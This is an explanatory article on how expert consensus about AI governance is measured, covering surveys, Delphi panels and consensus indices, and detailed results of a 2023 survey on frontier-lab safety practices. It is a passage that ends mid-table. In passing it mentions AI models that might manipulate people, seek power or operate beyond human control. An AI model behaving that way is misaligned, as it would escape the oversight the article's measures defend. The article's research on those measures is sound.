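# Expert consensus on AI governance priorities and how it is measured

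## Who the experts are and what counts as agreement

Expert consensus on AI governance is the agreement, or supposed agreement, among specialists about how governments and companies should handle the risks of the most capable AI systems. The evidence for it comes from surveys, expert panels, public statements with many signatures, and reports with many authors. Much of this evidence points the same way. Nearly all specialists who are asked say that AI companies should test their models for dangers and let outsiders check them. Some people take this agreement as support for a core set of safety practices. Others suspect that it results from who was asked and how the question was worded, or think that it hides a real division between people who fear different things.

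"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that build them. A governance measure is a specific practice, rule or institution meant to reduce the risks of AI. Companies can adopt one voluntarily or be required to by law. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) use "AI governance" to include what companies do voluntarily and "AI policy" for only the part made by public authorities.

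Five measures come up constantly. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, put the first four to specialists in roughly these terms:

- Pre-release risk assessment: the company identifies and evaluates the risks of a powerful model before releasing it.
- Tests for dangerous capabilities: the company checks whether a model could, for instance, aid misuse, manipulate people or seek power.
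- Third-party audit: an outside body examines the model before release (a separate version covers the company's internal governance).
- Incident reporting: the company reports accidents and near misses to the state and to other developers.
- Pre-release approval: a public authority has to permit the release.

None of the fifty statements in that survey is about pre-release approval. The closest is that a company should notify the state before deploying a powerful model, which leaves the decision with the company.

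### Four groups of experts

An AI policy expert specializes in AI governance, at a university, think tank, government, company or civil society organization. An AI researcher builds or studies AI systems. Staff of frontier companies may be policy experts or researchers, but they are a separate group because their employers would have to carry out most of the measures. Foreign policy and security officials know diplomacy, defense or intelligence, and AI is often one of many subjects they work on. This last group includes the 111 American practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), of whom 47 percent had experience in the Defense Department, 36 percent had experience in the State Department, and nearly a quarter had served in government for twenty years or more.

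In practice, groups of experts overlap. Schuett and colleagues let respondents name more than one sector. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, admitted anyone with at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk, so an engineer from an AI research lab and a lawyer from a policy think tank could both qualify. That rule is reasonable for a study of risks, but it makes "experts" a broader group than "AI policy experts" would be.

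A result for one group does not carry over to another, partly because the groups have different knowledge and interests. A researcher may know whether a test can detect a dangerous capability but not whether a regulator could enforce it. On notifying the state before release, Schuett and colleagues found an average rating of 0.5 among company staff, 1.0 in civil society and 1.5 among academics, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Across all fifty statements, however, company staff were the most favorable group, averaging 1.54 against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics, which suggests that they do not oppose oversight in general. The groups were small (25, 13 and 13 people), and only the company staff's lead in the overall averages was statistically significant, so the gap on notifying the state is at most weak evidence that the groups differ on it.

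Sources that draw on different groups often address different questions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) summarizes agreement among AI researchers about which research to pursue. Its contributors want policymakers to set up better reporting by frontier developers, but they present this as a request for help from "the policy community", which they treat as separate from their own. The document therefore does not show that policy experts support third-party audits. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that 64 percent of local policymakers agreed that government should regulate AI, 16 percent disagreed and 19 percent did not know. This result is useful, but local policymakers do not need expertise in AI to hold their posts.

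### Four ways of recording agreement

The simplest method is the one-off rating survey. Researchers list the people to invite (the sampling frame), write a set of statements, ask each person to rate every statement on a scale, and count the ratings. Schuett and colleagues chose sectors first, then organizations, then individuals, and then added some people outside those organizations. They took their statements from what companies already did or planned, from the literature, and from discussions with colleagues. In April and May 2023 they invited 92 people and received 51 responses. The median respondent finished in eleven minutes, or roughly 15 seconds per statement.

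A survey in which experts rate statements shows the distribution of opinion on each one, at one moment, among those who replied. It doesn't collect their reasons or the details of what they support. A respondent who strongly agreed with third-party audits may have had in mind a two-week inspection next year or a permanent inspectorate a decade from now, and the rating would be the same. The choice of invitees and the wording of the statements can also bias the result.

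Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, name three defining features of a Delphi study: several people with specialized knowledge, at least two rounds, and feedback on the interim results with a chance to respond. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds in late 2025. In September, their panel rated 24 risks from AI and could add written reasons. In October, the panelists saw charts of the group's answers and one another's anonymized reasons, and could revise their ratings. They repeated this step in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 stayed to the end.

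The Delphi method records panelists' reasons and reduces disagreements that rest on a misread definition, but it makes movement toward the group hard to interpret. Some panelists change their minds because they met a good argument, while others, as Schifano and Niederberger point out, may side with the majority to end the exercise. They cite work by Barrios and colleagues in which participants moved toward the group's opinion more readily when the agreement reported to them exceeded 75 percent. Birko, Dove and Özdemir (2015), in *Evaluation of Nine Consensus Indices in Delphi Foresight Research*, simulated a three-round Delphi a thousand times and found that panelists' readiness to conform strongly affected seven of nine common measures of consensus. A variant, the policy Delphi, aims to bring out the reasons for disagreement instead of seeking agreement.

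To produce a signed statement, a small group drafts a short text, circulates it to prominent people, and publishes it with the names of those who signed. The signatories have endorsed specific words in public, which is a greater commitment than answering a survey anonymously. But readers can't calculate a response rate, because they don't know how many people were invited to sign. Five hundred signatures might come from six hundred invitations or from fifty thousand. With 51 responses from 92 invitations, readers can at least work out that 41 people didn't respond. Signatures also don't show how strongly people agree, so someone who liked the cause but objected to half the text counts the same as a passionate supporter.

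The last instrument is the jointly written report, which contributors draft, comment on and revise until they have a text they can stand behind. It can include conditions and qualifications that a rating scale cannot, but it usually lacks a count of how many contributors agree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a "high level of agreement" among its contributors and "productive" discussion of some disagreements, but does not quantify either. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) sets out the benefits and risks of frontier AI and then states, "Experts disagree on the probability of these risks," without indicating how opinion divides.

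### Percentages, means and thresholds

Most claims of consensus rest on percentage agreement, the share of respondents who somewhat or strongly agree with a statement. This measure is easy to understand but leaves out a lot of information, including the difference between "somewhat" and "strongly". In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, pre-release risk assessment and internal review of research before publication both reached 98 percent agreement. Their mean ratings, on a scale from −2 to 2, were 1.9 and 1.7, so respondents agreed more strongly with the risk assessment.

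A mean leaves out people who answer "I don't know." Enterprise risk management, a framework for handling all of an organization's risks together, had a mean of 1.0, but a quarter of the respondents had no opinion on it, so the figure describes only the other three quarters. A mean also doesn't show how far apart the answers are.

To call a percentage "consensus", researchers need a consensus threshold, a level of agreement fixed in advance above which they will say that the experts agree. There is no standard threshold. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) examined a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Of these, 98 set out to assess consensus, but only 72 defined it. The most common definition was percentage agreement, with a median threshold of 75 percent. Researchers concluded in 86 of the studies that their experts had reached consensus,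 but they had specified a threshold beforehand in only 42 of those. In the other 44, a reader cannot rule out that they chose the threshold after seeing the results.

Practice since then looks only somewhat better. Schifano and Niederberger examined 490 health studies from 2018 to 2021 and excluded 194 because it was unclear whether they were Delphi studies or how they defined consensus. Of the 287 they kept, 81 percent used percentage agreement, mostly with a cut-off of 70, 75 or 80 percent, though cut-offs ranged from 40 to 100 percent. The rating scale also affects the result. In a comparison they cite by Lange and colleagues, a 75 percent cut-off produced the least consensus on a five-point scale and the most on a nine-point scale, where the definition covered a different number of scale points. Shang's *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* lists the definitions of "consensus" and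 "expert" among the method's unsettled questions.

AI studies differ just as much in what they count as consensus. Ojanen and colleagues call consensus high when more than 80 percent of answers fall in the same two adjacent categories (such as the two "desirable" ones), medium when more than 70 percent do, and low when more than 60 percent do. For ratings of who is vulnerable to a risk and who is responsible for it, Saeri and colleagues require at least 90 percent of answers to be within one point of the median (the middle answer when all are put in order) and more than 60 percent to be exactly on it.

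Suppose 100 people rate a proposal from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and 18 choose 3, 40 choose 4 and 42 choose 5. This is high consensus under the first rule because 82 percent agree, but no consensus under the second because only 40 people chose the median rating, 4. If 70 people instead choose 3 and 30 choose 4, the second rule yields a consensus even though only 30 percent of the panel supports the proposal.

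Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, object to percentage thresholds in general. They argue that the usual cut-offs are arbitrary and can overstate agreement, because people who give the same rating for incompatible reasons count as agreeing. They propose comparing the reasons too, and calling consensus strong only where people share them. The objection seems right, although their own definition of strong consensus still includes a 75 percent cut-off.

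One can also measure the spread directly. William Tastle and Mark Wierman devised an index for this purpose, which Tastle and Tastle (2006), in *Extending the Consensus Measure*, set out as follows:

consensus = 1 + Σ pᵢ × log₂(1 − |xᵢ − mean| / (max − min))

Here xᵢ is a point on the scale, pᵢ is the share of people who chose it, and max and min are the ends of the scale. For each point, the formula divides the distance from the mean by the width of the scale, subtracts the result from 1, takes the base-2 logarithm, and multiplies it by pᵢ. Each of these terms is zero or negative, so the further people's answers are from the mean, the more the sum lowers the index below 1.

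If 50 of the 100 people answer 1 and 50 answer 5, the mean is 3, and everyone is 2 points away from it on a scale 4 points wide. The logarithm of 1 − 2/4 is −1, so the index is 1 + (0.5 × −1) + (0.5 × −1) = 0. The mean is also 3 when all 100 people agree on 3, but then every distance is zero, the logarithm of 1 is 0, and the index is 1.

| Answers of 100 people (scale 1 to 5) | Percentage agreement | Mean | Index |
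|---|---|---|---|
| 50 choose 1, 50 choose 5 | 50% | 3.00 | 0 |
| 100 choose 3 | 0% | 3.00 | 1 |
| 20 choose each point | 40% | 3.00 | 0.43 |
| 18 choose 3, 40 choose 4, 42 choose 5 | 82% | 4.24 | 0.74 |
| 18 choose 1, 40 choose 4, 42 choose 5 | 82% | 3.88 | 0.45 |

The last two rows matter most for reading AI surveys. Percentage agreement is 82 percent in both, but the index drops from 0.74 when the other 18 people are indifferent to 0.45 when they are strongly opposed. As the second row shows, the index measures how close the answers are to one another but does not measure their direction. A panel that unanimously rejected a proposal would also score 1, so the index is useful only alongside the mean.

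### Support, priority and forecast

Surveys of experts mix questions about what people support, what they would put first, and what they expect to happen. The answers are all reported as percentages, so they look alike in a headline. Institute for Security and Technology researchers asked the same officials all three kinds of question. In the part on cybersecurity, 93 percent supported some regulatory standard. Asked about threats to national security, 72 percent placed misuse of AI by adversaries among their top three. And 33 percent expected AI to be operating beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it.

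A respondent who rates fifty measures one at a time can agree with all of them, since they don't have to choose which should get limited money, staff or political attention. Agreement tends to fall when respondents have to set priorities. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to pick three of the 24 risks as top concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks, the most popular choice, was picked by 26.8 percent of the experts, compared with the 12.5 percent expected for each risk if they had picked at random. The same panel had reached consensus on many ratings of who was most vulnerable and who was most responsible. Rankings can also force an order that people do not hold. Some of the panelists that Ojanen and colleagues consulted found the ranking questions hard because they considered many options equally important, and the researchers dropped the format for the second round.

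Experts' forecasts can also differ from what they want. Ojanen and colleagues had their European panel rate the same statements twice, once for desirability and once for probability. One statement was that the EU would establish new ways for citizens to take part in AI governance, such as citizen panels. Greater citizen participation was among the directions the experts found most desirable, but they thought it less likely to happen. Someone who saw only the probability ratings could have wrongly concluded that the experts opposed it.

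A forecast of harm also does not show support for any particular remedy. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if organizations and governments carried on as before. But they did not ask the experts which measures would work or which ones anyone should adopt.

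## The case that experts agree on a core of safety practices

People who hold this view argue that experts can disagree about how likely a catastrophe is, or when it might come, and still want companies to take the same steps before releasing a powerful model. *New Survey*, which summarizes 2023 results from Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, reported "broad consensus" among specialists from companies, universities and civil society on most of a list of fifty practices. If that is right, governments can base standards and laws on the practices specialists already support, without waiting for the argument about risk to end.

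Schuett and colleagues describe how a company's practice becomes law. Companies experiment with ways of managing risk, some of these become accepted best practice, standards bodies draw on them, and legislators turn the standards into law. The survey was meant to help with the second step. They thought its findings could also help companies look for gaps in their own procedures, and help officials who were then drafting the EU's AI Act and planning rules in Britain and the United States.

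Their statements were abstract, and they suspected that more specific ones would have drawn less agreement. But they called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", since others could work out the details once the broad idea had support. This is a fair defense of abstract statements where a law sets a general duty and leaves the rest to a standards body. It helps less when a legislator has to decide how long auditors can examine a model and what they may see.

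### How the 2023 survey worked

The researchers, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked what "AGI labs" should do. They defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and AGI labs as companies with the stated goal of building it, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They also counted Microsoft and Meta because those companies did similar work.

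Fifty-one people replied, 55 percent of those invited. They rated statements of the form "AGI labs should..." on a five-point scale from −2 to 2, where 0 is neutral, or answered "I don't know". Thirty statements were compulsory and twenty were optional, and between 36 and 39 people answered each optional one.

The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance and kept the answers anonymous. Thirty-three respondents let them publish their names, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jason Matheny of the think tank RAND. On May 5, three days before the survey closed, the researchers held a workshop for the same invitees on how to create and implement safety practices, and reminded the 21 attendees to fill in the survey. Some respondents may therefore have discussed the subject with colleagues before answering, but the results were so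 lopsided that this probably didn't matter much.

### What the respondents supported

The average rating was positive for all fifty statements. The mean across statements was 1.39, roughly halfway between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree", and only 4.5 percent of the 2,285 ratings indicated disagreement.

Schuett and colleagues single out five practices that 98 percent of respondents supported:

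- Pre-release risk assessment.
- Tests for dangerous capabilities.
- Third-party audits of powerful models before release.
- Safety restrictions after release, for instance on who can use a model, how, and whether it can access the internet.
- Red teaming, in which outsiders commissioned by the company attack a model to find its weaknesses before release.

With 51 respondents, 98 percent agreement means that all but one agreed. One respondent was neutral on risk assessment, one was neutral on safety restrictions, and one answered "don't know" on dangerous capabilities. One somewhat disagreed with third-party audits, and one strongly disagreed with red teaming. Two more practices, monitoring released systems and reviewing research for possible harms before publishing it, reached 98 percent with slightly lower mean scores. The mean for monitoring was 1.75, against 1.76 for red teaming, so the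 cutoff at five practices is arbitrary.

The table lists all fifty practices in order of mean rating. An asterisk marks the optional statements.

| Practice | Agree | Disagree | Don't know | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before release | 98% | 0% | 0% | 1.90 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 98% | 0% | 2% | 1.88 |
| Commission third-party model audits | 98% | 2% | 0% | 1.80 |
| Restrict use for safety after release | 98% | 0% | 0% | 1.80 |
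| Commission outside red teams | 98% | 2% | 0% | 1.76 |
| Monitor released systems and their uses | 98% | 2% | 0% | 1.75 |
| Use state-of-the-art safety and alignment techniques | 96% | 2% | 0% | 1.75 |
| Have a plan for security incidents* | 97% | 3% | 0% | 1.74 |
| Keep testing for dangerous capabilities after release* | 97% | 3% | 0% | 1.73 |
| Report safety incidents | 96% | 2% | 2% | 1.72 |
| Have a significant share of staff work on safety | 96% | 0% | 0% | 1.69 |
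| Review research for harms before publication | 98% | 2% | 0% | 1.69 |
| Have and practice an emergency response plan | 96% | 2% | 0% | 1.65 |
| Assess risks before training | 94% | 6% | 0% | 1.65 |
| Protect against espionage* | 97% | 3% | 0% | 1.63 |
| Pause development if sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear | 92% | 4% | 0% | 1.61 |
| Increase outside scrutiny as capabilities grow | 94% | 2% | 2% | 1.58 |
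| Reward people who report flaws | 94% | 2% | 2% | 1.50 |
| Publish a strategy for keeping systems safe* | 90% | 0% | 8% | 1.50 |
| Share security information within the industry* | 92% | 0% | 3% | 1.49 |
| Comply with information security standards | 78% | 6% | 14% | 1.48 |
| Publish results of internal risk assessments* | 86% | 3% | 5% | 1.43 |
| Require two people for critical decisions* | 84% | 3% | 8% | 1.43 |
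| Publish results of outside scrutiny* | 89% | 3% | 5% | 1.42 |
| Build up to military-grade information security | 88% | 6% | 2% | 1.40 |
| Have a board risk committee* | 81% | 5% | 11% | 1.39 |
| Have a chief risk officer* | 79% | 3% | 11% | 1.38 |
| Explain how high-stakes decisions are made* | 87% | 5% | 3% | 1.38 |
| Publish views on the risks of AGI | 86% | 2% | 4% | 1.37 |
| Screen customers* | 87% | 0% | 3% | 1.35 |
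| Commission third-party governance audits* | 86% | 3% | 5% | 1.34 |
| Check the background of key staff* | 82% | 5% | 5% | 1.33 |
| Contain dangerous models | 80% | 6% | 6% | 1.33 |
| Release models in stages | 92% | 4% | 0% | 1.33 |
| Track all copies of a model's parameters* | 77% | 3% | 8% | 1.31 |
| Have an internal audit team | 86% | 6% | 0% | 1.29 |
| Do not open-source powerful models unless shown to be safe | 84% | 14% | 0% | 1.25 |
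| Give independent researchers access | 84% | 6% | 4% | 1.22 |
| Consider release only through a controlled interface | 76% | 8% | 8% | 1.19 |
| Avoid hype | 86% | 2% | 0% | 1.18 |
| Increase training compute only gradually | 80% | 4% | 4% | 1.16 |
| Treat significant updates like new models | 80% | 14% | 2% | 1.14 |
| Register large training runs with the state | 78% | 10% | 4% | 1.06 |
| Adopt enterprise risk management | 57% | 6% | 25% | 1.00 |
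| Treat internal use like outside release* | 78% | 8% | 3% | 0.97 |
| Notify the state before release | 73% | 10% | 6% | 0.90 |
| Notify people a model will harm* | 56% | 6% | 22% | 0.89 |
| Let other companies' researchers examine models* | 59% | 15% | 18% | 0.72 |
| Avoid jumps in capability* | 57% | 16% | 11% | 0.64 |
| Notify other companies before release* | 42% | 13% | 16% | 0.44 |

By the 75 percent threshold typical of Delphi studies, 44 of the 50 practices would count as consensus. That threshold seems too low to identify a "core". Eleven practices meet a stricter test, that at least three quarters of respondents strongly agreed. These are the first ten in the table and risk assessment before training. They share a fairly coherent theme: a company should look for dangers before it trains and releases a model, let outsiders look too, keep monitoring it afterward, and report what goes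 wrong.

The order within this group means little, because one person's answer moves a percentage by two points, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table means more. Notifying other companies before release had the lowest mean, 0.44, and was the only practice without majority support. The next lowest means were for avoiding jumps in capability (not releasing a model much more capable than any existing one), letting other companies' researchers examine a model, notifying people a model will harm, and notifying the state.

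Three of these five practices would have a company tell someone about a model before releasing it, and a fourth would let competitors inspect the model. Respondents may have disliked these ideas or, as Schuett and colleagues suggest, doubted that companies would manage to carry them out. Workshop participants named antitrust law as an obstacle to practices that require companies to cooperate, and the race between companies as an obstacle to best practices generally. Either obstacle could explain a lukewarm rating from someone who would welcome the practice if companies were competing less intensely.

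Support also varied for practices that involve the state. Respondents favored reporting accidents and near misses to the state and other companies (a mean of 1.72) much more strongly than registering large training runs with the state (1.06) or notifying it before a release (0.90). Schuett and colleagues speculate that respondents were unsure which public body would receive the registrations, since the statement didn't specify one.

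Enterprise risk management drew the most "I don't know" answers (25 percent), followed by notifying people a model will harm (22 percent), letting other companies' researchers examine models (18 percent), notifying other companies (16 percent) and complying with information security standards (14 percent). The researchers blamed their own wording for the enterprise risk management result, because the statement named two frameworks that many respondents had probably never heard of.

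Information security standards drew the most strong disagreement. Three of 51 people strongly disagreed that companies should comply with them, while 31 strongly agreed. The statement gave specific standards as examples, so the three may have objected to those rather than to following standards in general. If mild disagreement is also counted, the most opposed practice was avoiding jumps in capability, which 6 of 37 people disagreed with.

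Respondents could also name practices missing from the list, and they suggested fifty more. Only two were suggested by more than one person: an internal review board and a "merge-and-assist" clause, under which a company would stop competing with a rival close to building AGI and help it instead. The respondents therefore wanted more than the original fifty practices, but they did not already share a second agenda.

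### Why company staff agreed so much

About half of the respondents (25 of 51) worked at the companies that would have to adopt the practices, and they were the most favorable group. This finding appeals to people who think experts agree, and Schuett and colleagues took it to suggest that those closest to the technology endorse the practices most.

However, the evidence that company staff gave higher ratings than other groups is weaker than it looks. The statistical test pooled all the ratings, so someone who rated fifty statements counted as fifty observations. This overstates the certainty of a difference between a few dozen people. The overall averages are also hard to reconcile with the paper's sector means for each statement. Averaging those means gives 1.42 for company staff, 1.45 for academics and 1.34 for civil society, but the published overall averages are 1.54, 1.16 and 1.36. The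 two calculations may cover different people, since the paper reports 13 academics in one place and 11 in another. It is safer to conclude that company staff were about as favorable as everyone else, which is enough to support the case for a shared core.

The groups seemed to differ on individual practices, though none of these differences was statistically significant. Company staff were less supportive of pausing development when sufficiently dangerous capabilities appear (1.36, against 1.91 for other respondents) and of registering large training runs (0.87, against 1.32). They were much more supportive of letting other companies' researchers examine a model (1.22, against 0.25). If these differences are real, they suggest that company staff readily accept scrutiny, even from rivals, but are more hesitant about practices that would stop their work or involve the state early.

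The general enthusiasm has other possible explanations. Some of the statements described what companies already did or planned, which is easy for employees to endorse. The invited company staff may also have cared more about safety than their colleagues. *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025), one of two reviews commissioned by The Unjournal, raises an over-representation of safety-minded people as a possible bias of the whole sample.

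### A second survey, on what would work

A year and a half later, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) examined which measures would reduce particular risks, rather than what companies should do. It divided "systemic risk", the EU AI Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models, into four areas: disruption of critical infrastructure; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; and discrimination and bias.

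Of the 303 experts invited, 76 took part (25 percent). They included AI safety specialists and people with knowledge of one of the four areas. This is an advantage over the 2023 survey, whose authors regretted leaving out fields such as safety engineering. A specialist in biological weapons or elections has less reason to favor a practice just because it is popular among people who work on AI safety.

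The experts judged whether each of 27 measures that the researchers had found in the literature would be effective against the risks and, separately, whether it was technically feasible. The distinction is useful because a measure can seem excellent in theory when nobody knows how to carry it out. The experts considered a broad range of the measures both effective and feasible. However, a technically feasible measure can still be too expensive for a small company or impossible to get through a legislature.

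Three measures came out on top:

- reporting safety incidents and sharing security information (one combined measure)
- third-party audits of models before release
- pre-release risk assessment

More than 60 percent of the experts agreed that these three measures were effective in each of the four areas. The three were also the most popular when experts chose a preferred combination of up to ten measures, each appearing in more than 40 percent of the combinations. Forty percent is not much higher than chance, since each measure would have appeared in 37 percent of the combinations if every expert had picked ten of the 27 at random. The stronger evidence is that the same three led on both questions and that most experts rated them effective against risks as different as biological weapons and discrimination.

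Uuk and colleagues caution that judging a measure effective is not the same as endorsing it. An expert may believe that audits would reduce the risk of a biological attack and still oppose them because they favor large companies that can afford the auditors. Their survey therefore cannot directly confirm the 2023 result, but it adds a reason for that result, since many specialists think the practices people say companies should adopt would do some good.

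### Where the two lists meet

| Practice | 2023 survey: agree that companies should do it | 2024 survey: effective against systemic risks |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release | 98% (mean 1.90) | Top three |
| Third-party model audits before release | 98% (mean 1.80) | Top three |
| Reporting safety incidents | 96% (mean 1.72) | Top three, combined with sharing security information |
| Sharing security information | 92% (mean 1.49) | Top three, combined with reporting safety incidents |
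| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 98% (mean 1.88) | Outside the top three |
| Safety restrictions after release | 98% (mean 1.80) | Outside the top three |
| Outside red teaming before release | 98% (mean 1.76) | Outside the top three |

Risk assessment, third-party audits and incident reporting are high on both lists, so they are the strongest candidates for the core. Sharing security information is a weaker candidate because it did well in 2023 but wasn't near the top, and its 2024 result can't be separated from that of incident reporting.

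Experts may still value the other practices in the table. A serious risk assessment of a frontier model would almost certainly include tests for dangerous capabilities, so experts who chose the assessment may have taken the tests for granted. The percentages in the two surveys are also not comparable, because it is easier to agree that a company should assess risks than to say that the assessment would protect elections.

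The surveys are also not fully independent of each other. Noemi Dreksler of the Centre for the Governance of AI co-wrote both, and Uuk and colleagues knew of the 2023 survey, which they describe as the only earlier one of its kind. Sharing an author doesn't mean the surveys share the same errors, but a repeat by researchers with no connection to the first survey would be stronger evidence.

### What later surveys have asked

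Both surveys are now dated, and no later survey appears to have repeated either set of questions. *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety"* calls for a similar survey with more careful sampling and question design.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a successor and is by some of the same people. It used the same five-point scale, but its 98 statements were about thresholds, meaning points fixed in advance beyond which a model needs extra precautions. Of the 379 people invited, mostly from the network of AI experts run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mainly rich countries, 166 took part. Nearly a quarter of those who gave their sector worked in the public sector. The answers date from September and October 2024, the year before publication.

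Support holds up for the survey's statements that are close to the core practices, but it depends more on the details. Respondents agreed that someone should check before release whether a model exceeds a threshold (a mean of 1.46), and they wanted accredited third parties to do the checking (1.28). When the statement allowed auditors without accreditation, the mean fell to 0.46, below the 0.79 for companies checking themselves. The 2023 statement on third-party audits, which had a mean of 1.80, did not specify who the auditors would be. Much of that support may have been for vetted auditors.

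Support for pausing also depended on the circumstances. Respondents backed pausing development and release when a model crosses a "red line", a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards (1.27). Support was weaker when a model exceeds a lesser capability threshold and the company can't put adequate safeguards in place (0.83).

Respondents also rejected some statements, which counts against the suspicion that such experts will agree with anything. They firmly disagreed that companies alone should set the thresholds (−1.43) and mildly disagreed that governments alone should (−0.42). The survey also gives some support to the hint from 2023 that industry is wary of official oversight. Private-sector respondents averaged 0.5 on telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, while everyone else averaged 1.33. The confidence interval for that difference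 excludes zero, but among 98 statements a few such differences would appear by chance, and "private sector" covers far more than frontier companies.

Other recent surveys moved further from the original questions. Saeri and colleagues asked about risks and who is responsible for them. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) used those ratings to compare expert opinion with American federal policy. The ratings can show that the law neglects a risk, but not which practice experts would use to address it. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report foreign policy experts' predictions about the world in 2035. Ojanen and colleagues did ask which policies were desirable, but they did so in Europe and covered a much wider agenda. Their panel strongly supported digital public infrastructure and antitrust measures,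 while many members were skeptical of the debate about the safety of advanced AI. That is a reason to doubt that the 2023 list would score as well with every group of AI policy experts.

Supporters of the core practices have started working on the details that the first survey left for later. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders should assess the leading companies' safety and security practices as well as their models. The contributors come from more than two dozen organizations, including universities, think tanks, model-testing groups and an AI insurance company. Each wrote, researched or reviewed at least one section, so being listed does not imply endorsement of the whole paper. None of them lists a frontier AI company as an affiliation.

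## The case that the agreement comes from who is asked and how

Some skeptics argue that surveys like the one from 2023 would find agreement whatever the wider profession thought. Suppose researchers invite people who already worry about a danger and ask whether companies should take various sensible precautions, without mentioning what these would cost. Such a survey could reach 98 percent agreement without any dishonesty, because hardly anyone who answers has a reason to say no. People who think the danger is exaggerated either aren't invited or ignore the invitation, and people who would object to the cost aren't asked to consider it.

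### Who gets invited

A survey cannot capture the opinions of people outside its sampling frame, the list from which respondents are drawn. Schuett and colleagues concede that their frame was probably biased toward experts they knew, and that it leaned strongly toward people with a record in AGI safety and governance. Of the 33 respondents who let them publish their names, 11 gave Google DeepMind as an affiliation. Two worked at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, and one gave the Centre for the Governance of AI, which ran the survey. None of the 51 respondents reported working in government.

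A different sampling frame can produce a very different group of "experts". About half of the 2023 respondents worked at the companies in question. In the panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled in 2025, only nine people did (4 percent of those who named a type of organization), and twelve worked in government.

Hand-picking is normal in a small field with no register of members, and Schuett and colleagues argue that their 92 invitees included a large share of the field's leading experts. This is a good defense of the survey as a measure of what prominent AGI safety specialists think, but a poor defense of a headline about "AI experts", a group that includes people who have spent their careers on data protection or labor law.

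Surveying worried people doesn't guarantee agreement on a remedy, though. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) surveyed 54 specialists, 91 percent of them based in Europe or North America. The paper warns that people already concerned about AI-driven disinformation may have been more likely to take part, which would inflate estimates of the threat. As the title indicates, the respondents still disagreed about what to do.

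### The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

A dispute over a more recent survey shows how hard it is to settle whether a frame is fair. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for people who lead work on risks to humanity's survival, polled attendees. They published the answers of the 59 who consented. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25 percent. Forty-three wanted their community to devote more resources to the danger that people will use AI to seize power, for instance by setting up a permanent authoritarian state.

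One critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared the outlook of a single intellectual cluster, centered on effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and a few offices where its members work. The reading list included memos by prominent members of that cluster urging more attention to AI-enabled seizures of power. The organizers then polled the readers and presented the result as the view of the field's leaders. The critic guessed that the cluster accounted for about 30 percent of thinking on the subject. Another commenter named five other groups with a claim to be heard, including campaigners for a pause and academic machine-learning researchers. An attendee thought about half of the five were decently represented.

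The organizer who replied agreed that the point about selection was fair for an event about existential risk, but thought the critic had exaggerated the memos' effect. The organizers had highlighted some memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes. Many attendees would have considered these questions beforehand, and many had probably answered before reading much, though the organizer admitted to not having full data on that.

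The critic was right about the frame, and the organizer hardly disputed it, but neither could show how much the reading mattered. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a similar problem with a poll taken before and after a Harvard talk arguing that AI threatens human existence. Only some of the roughly 180 people present completed the surveys, and although the polling was anonymous, they may have felt pressure to raise their estimates after hearing the argument.

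However, the summit survey is evidence that a narrow invitation list does not ensure agreement. Respondents' estimates of the risk ranged from 5 to 95 percent, and the organizer concluded that leaders in the field hold a wide range of views.

### Who replies

Non-response can bias a survey even if the invitation list is perfect. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which reports a much older survey, quotes a conference speaker who refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". The survey asked when high-level machine intelligence (roughly, AI able to do most human jobs) would arrive, and the researchers worried that people who found the idea confused would stay away. They picked 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to respond. Three replied, and none gave an unusually late date. That is mildly reassuring, but the other 25 may well have included those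 with the strongest objections.

The possible effect of non-response on the 2023 survey can be calculated. Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded. All 51 answered the question about whether companies should commission third-party audits of powerful models before release, and 50 agreed that they should. If none of the 41 who did not respond would have agreed, support among everyone invited was 50/92, or 54 percent. If all of them would have, it was 91/92, or 99 percent.

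Fewer people rated the optional statements, so the number who answered each question matters. The table gives the same calculation for a few other statements, counting "I don't know" as not agreeing.

| Practice | Answered | Agreed | Lowest possible support among the 92 | Highest possible support among the 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits | 51 | 50 | 54% | 99% |
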